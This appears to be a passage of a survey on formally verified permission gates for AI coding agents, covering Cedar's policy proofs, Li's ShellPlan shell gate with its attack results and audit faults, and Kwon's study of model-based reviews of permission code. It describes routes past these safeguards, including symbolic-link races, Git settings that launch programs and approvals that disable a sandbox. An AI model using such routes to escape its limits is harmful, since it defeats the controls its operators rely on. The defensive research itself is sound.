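Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, keeps the rules separate from the application and has one engine to apply them. The application sends the engine a request that names a user, an action and a resource. The engine allows the request if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. A harness could use Cedar by treating the agent's session as the user and a file as the resource.

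*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of checking Cedar's engine. The developers first wrote a short model of the engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved, among other things, that a matching "forbid" policy always wins, that the engine refuses a request when no "permit" policy matches, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. These proofs cover every possible input to the model. The developers then generated millions of random policies and requests each day and compared the model's answers with those of the Rust production code. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the production code 15,693.

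Work on the model and its proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing uncovered 21. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the model with the production code, and the other 11 from testing general properties, such as whether a policy stays the same after the software prints it and reads it back. In one disagreement between the model and the production code, the model was wrong because it rejected a valid internet address.

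Each method missed things the other could find. One of the four bugs could make the model's policy checker run forever, and random testing was very unlikely to produce the input that triggered it. Both methods missed a fault that made the parser accept certain malformed policies, because the proofs don't cover the parser, which has no Lean model, and the random tests produced only well-formed policies. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their testing missed. Random testing also depends on the quality of its inputs. In a typical run of one generator, over a third of the conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested almost nothing, so the developers added a better generator.

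Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so if a "forbid" policy fails, another policy may allow a request that should have been blocked. Cedar's policy checker can prevent this. The developers proved that a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as a reference to a property that doesn't exist, as long as the data have the declared form.

According to *Cedar* (2024), policies in the Cedar language translate exactly into logical formulas, so a solver can also determine whether two versions of a policy allow the same requests. A team that tidies its rules could then confirm that it has not changed any permission by accident, a check that ordinary rules files don't offer.

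Cedar's approach gives far stronger evidence than Madatha's 45 test inputs, but it solves a narrower problem. Cedar can decide whether an agent may write to a given file, but it can't determine which files a shell command would write to, so the harness has to supply that information.

### How ShellPlan handles a command

ShellPlan is Li's attempt to supply it for a limited set of commands. It replaces both the gate's parser and the shell:

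1. **Compile.** ShellPlan turns the command into a structured plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files it reads from or writes to through redirection. It understands only part of Bash, and refers anything else for approval.
2. **Check the plan.** Each program must be permitted, and its arguments must match a description of safe forms. For example, a text tool that treats a second file name as its output may receive only one. Only settings for language, time zone and display may accompany a command.
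3. **Check Git.** Before Git starts, ShellPlan inspects the project's Git configuration and refuses any setting that isn't on a short list, because some settings start other programs.
4. **Run the plan.** ShellPlan fills in variables and file patterns, checks the resulting arguments again, confirms that the program is outside the workspace and starts it directly. No shell reads the text a second time.

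None of these steps changes the sandbox, so an approval can't switch it off as an allow rule does in Codex.

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of this design. The first concerns which programs start. If ShellPlan doesn't approve a command, it runs nothing except a few fixed, read-only checks of its own. If it does approve the command, ShellPlan itself starts only programs from the approved plan and those same checks, and it passes no part of the command to a shell.

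The second theorem concerns effects. It covers every process, including those that the approved programs start, and every file they write. Under a read-only policy, the only files that can change are temporary files from a sorting tool and the index that Git refreshes when it reports a project's state. Any further processes can come only from the user's own trusted configuration. This theorem applies only if every program in the plan has a description of safe arguments, and it rests on two assumptions:

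- Environment variables, settings and programs outside the workspace are trustworthy, as in Li's tests of the other gates.
- Each described program behaves as its description states.

To test the second assumption, Li checked how the real programs read 1,213 options. In the first round, all but nine matched their descriptions. After corrections, all of them did. In another 765 runs with permitted Git settings, no unexpected program started. These results apply to the versions Li tested, so a team that updates its tools needs to repeat the tests.

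### ShellPlan's results and costs

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's six test sets. It also allowed none of 316 other commands that weren't read-only, and referred 7.5% of 161 harmless commands to the user, compared with 23% for Codex's gate. The 90 attack runs described earlier belong to a larger comparison, in which Li also gave each of the ten models ten harmless tasks. Nobody was available to approve anything:

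| | No gate | Roo Code's gate | A model as judge | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 90 | 62 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | 93 | 84 | 87 | 74 |
| Typical checking time per task | None | 2.1 milliseconds | 6.1 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds |

Weaker models accounted for most of the 19 lost tasks. The six strongest completed all 60 harmless tasks without a gate and 56 with ShellPlan. The other four dropped from 33 of 40 to 18, because they were worse at finding another way after a refusal. Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary work.

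Li tested ShellPlan on 60 recorded agent sessions, following a plan registered in advance. In 48 sessions from one collection, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In the 12 sessions from OpenHands, it admitted 0 of 108, because that harness begins every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Changing folder and using a line-numbering program not on its list caused nearly 90% of all refusals. Both problems seem fixable, but the OpenHands result shows how much a strict gate depends on the way a particular harness writes commands.

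ShellPlan is more seriously limited when an agent needs to edit files or run tests. In its mode for writing to the workspace, it permitted only 2 of 20 ordinary file changes in one configuration and 4 in another. When Li allowed the sessions to run their tests, 44 of the 398 admitted commands had effects that the policy forbade, all caused by the test program. The second theorem doesn't cover test programs, which run the project's own code, so an agent that uses them still depends on the sandbox. ShellPlan is best suited to read-only work such as code review.

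### Faults that Li's audits found

The design went through three rounds of line-by-line review and automated testing. The first round found 15 separate faults, including 8 security faults, and the second found 18, including 6 in security. In one of these, someone could replace a folder with a symbolic link after ShellPlan had approved a write but before it opened the file. ShellPlan now checks the path again when it opens the file.

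The third round covered the version that produced the results above. None of its 21 working attacks succeeded against ShellPlan, but it exposed a flaw in how ShellPlan protects Git's records. ShellPlan didn't recognise a Git folder prepared with symbolic links inside, so it allowed writes to the folder's configuration when workspace writing was on. The proof still holds because the formal guarantee rules out writes only to Git folders that ShellPlan recognises. In 52 follow-up commands, ShellPlan never ran a program from such a folder, whereas Bash did so 20 times.

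Two other faults gave wrong output. In one, a nested command received no input where Bash would have passed it some text. That doesn't violate the policy, but an agent could make a bad decision based on the result. Li also ran a stress test in which another process kept swapping a folder while ShellPlan wrote to it. No write left the workspace in 1,000 attempts, but 741 ended in an unhandled error.

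### Reviewing permission code with a model

Many teams will ask a model to review their enforcement code long before they attempt a proof. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (September 2026), Kwon tested whether a structured procedure improves such reviews. The model reviewed five files from coding agents and related tools, mostly permission code, in which a quality engineer had already found eight problems. The structured prompt told the model to examine design, security, interfaces and maintainability separately, and then to challenge its own findings. The comparison prompt was a single sentence asking for all design and security defects.

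At first the structured review seemed better, with 2 of the 8 problems fully identified against none. But both reviews had taken place in one session, and the person who scored them knew which was which. In a repeat with separate sessions and blind scoring, the structured review found 6 of 24 and the simple one 5 of 24. (Each method had three attempts at the same eight problems.)

Kwon then registered a larger test of 184 runs, which added eight files with publicly known security flaws. Counting partial matches, the structured prompt found 7.3 percentage points fewer defects than the single sentence. Counting only full matches, the difference was 6.3 points, small enough to be chance, while using a larger model instead of a smaller one gained 16.7 points. The structured prompt was also far longer, so its length may have caused the worse results. A team with limited time would probably gain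 more from a stronger model than from a longer checklist.

Kwon also ran Semgrep with standard rules on the four files that contained code. It reported nothing, which is consistent with the standard rules' low scores on OpenClaw. But a model's findings need checking too. When other models regraded the first study's findings without being told their source, no finding kept its top severity rating, and some turned out to be false.

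### What a proof leaves open

A proof can't show that the policy is right. Li's policy doesn't cover reading confidential files, so a command that prints a saved password from outside the workspace can satisfy both theorems. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy. Cedar's solver can show that a rule change altered a permission, but someone still has to decide whether the old permission was correct.

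The assumptions can also become false after the proof. If the file editor or a plug-in server lets the agent change a program or setting outside the workspace, the second theorem no longer applies, even though ShellPlan hasn't changed. Each assumption therefore needs something that enforces it, such as a sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace whichever tool the agent uses.

Finally, a proof covers only the code its model describes. Cedar's parser is outside its Lean model, and the program that Codex could run at start-up from an untrusted project never went through ShellPlan. A team that relies on a proved component should mark which cells in the table of routes and rules that component covers, and keep testing the rest.
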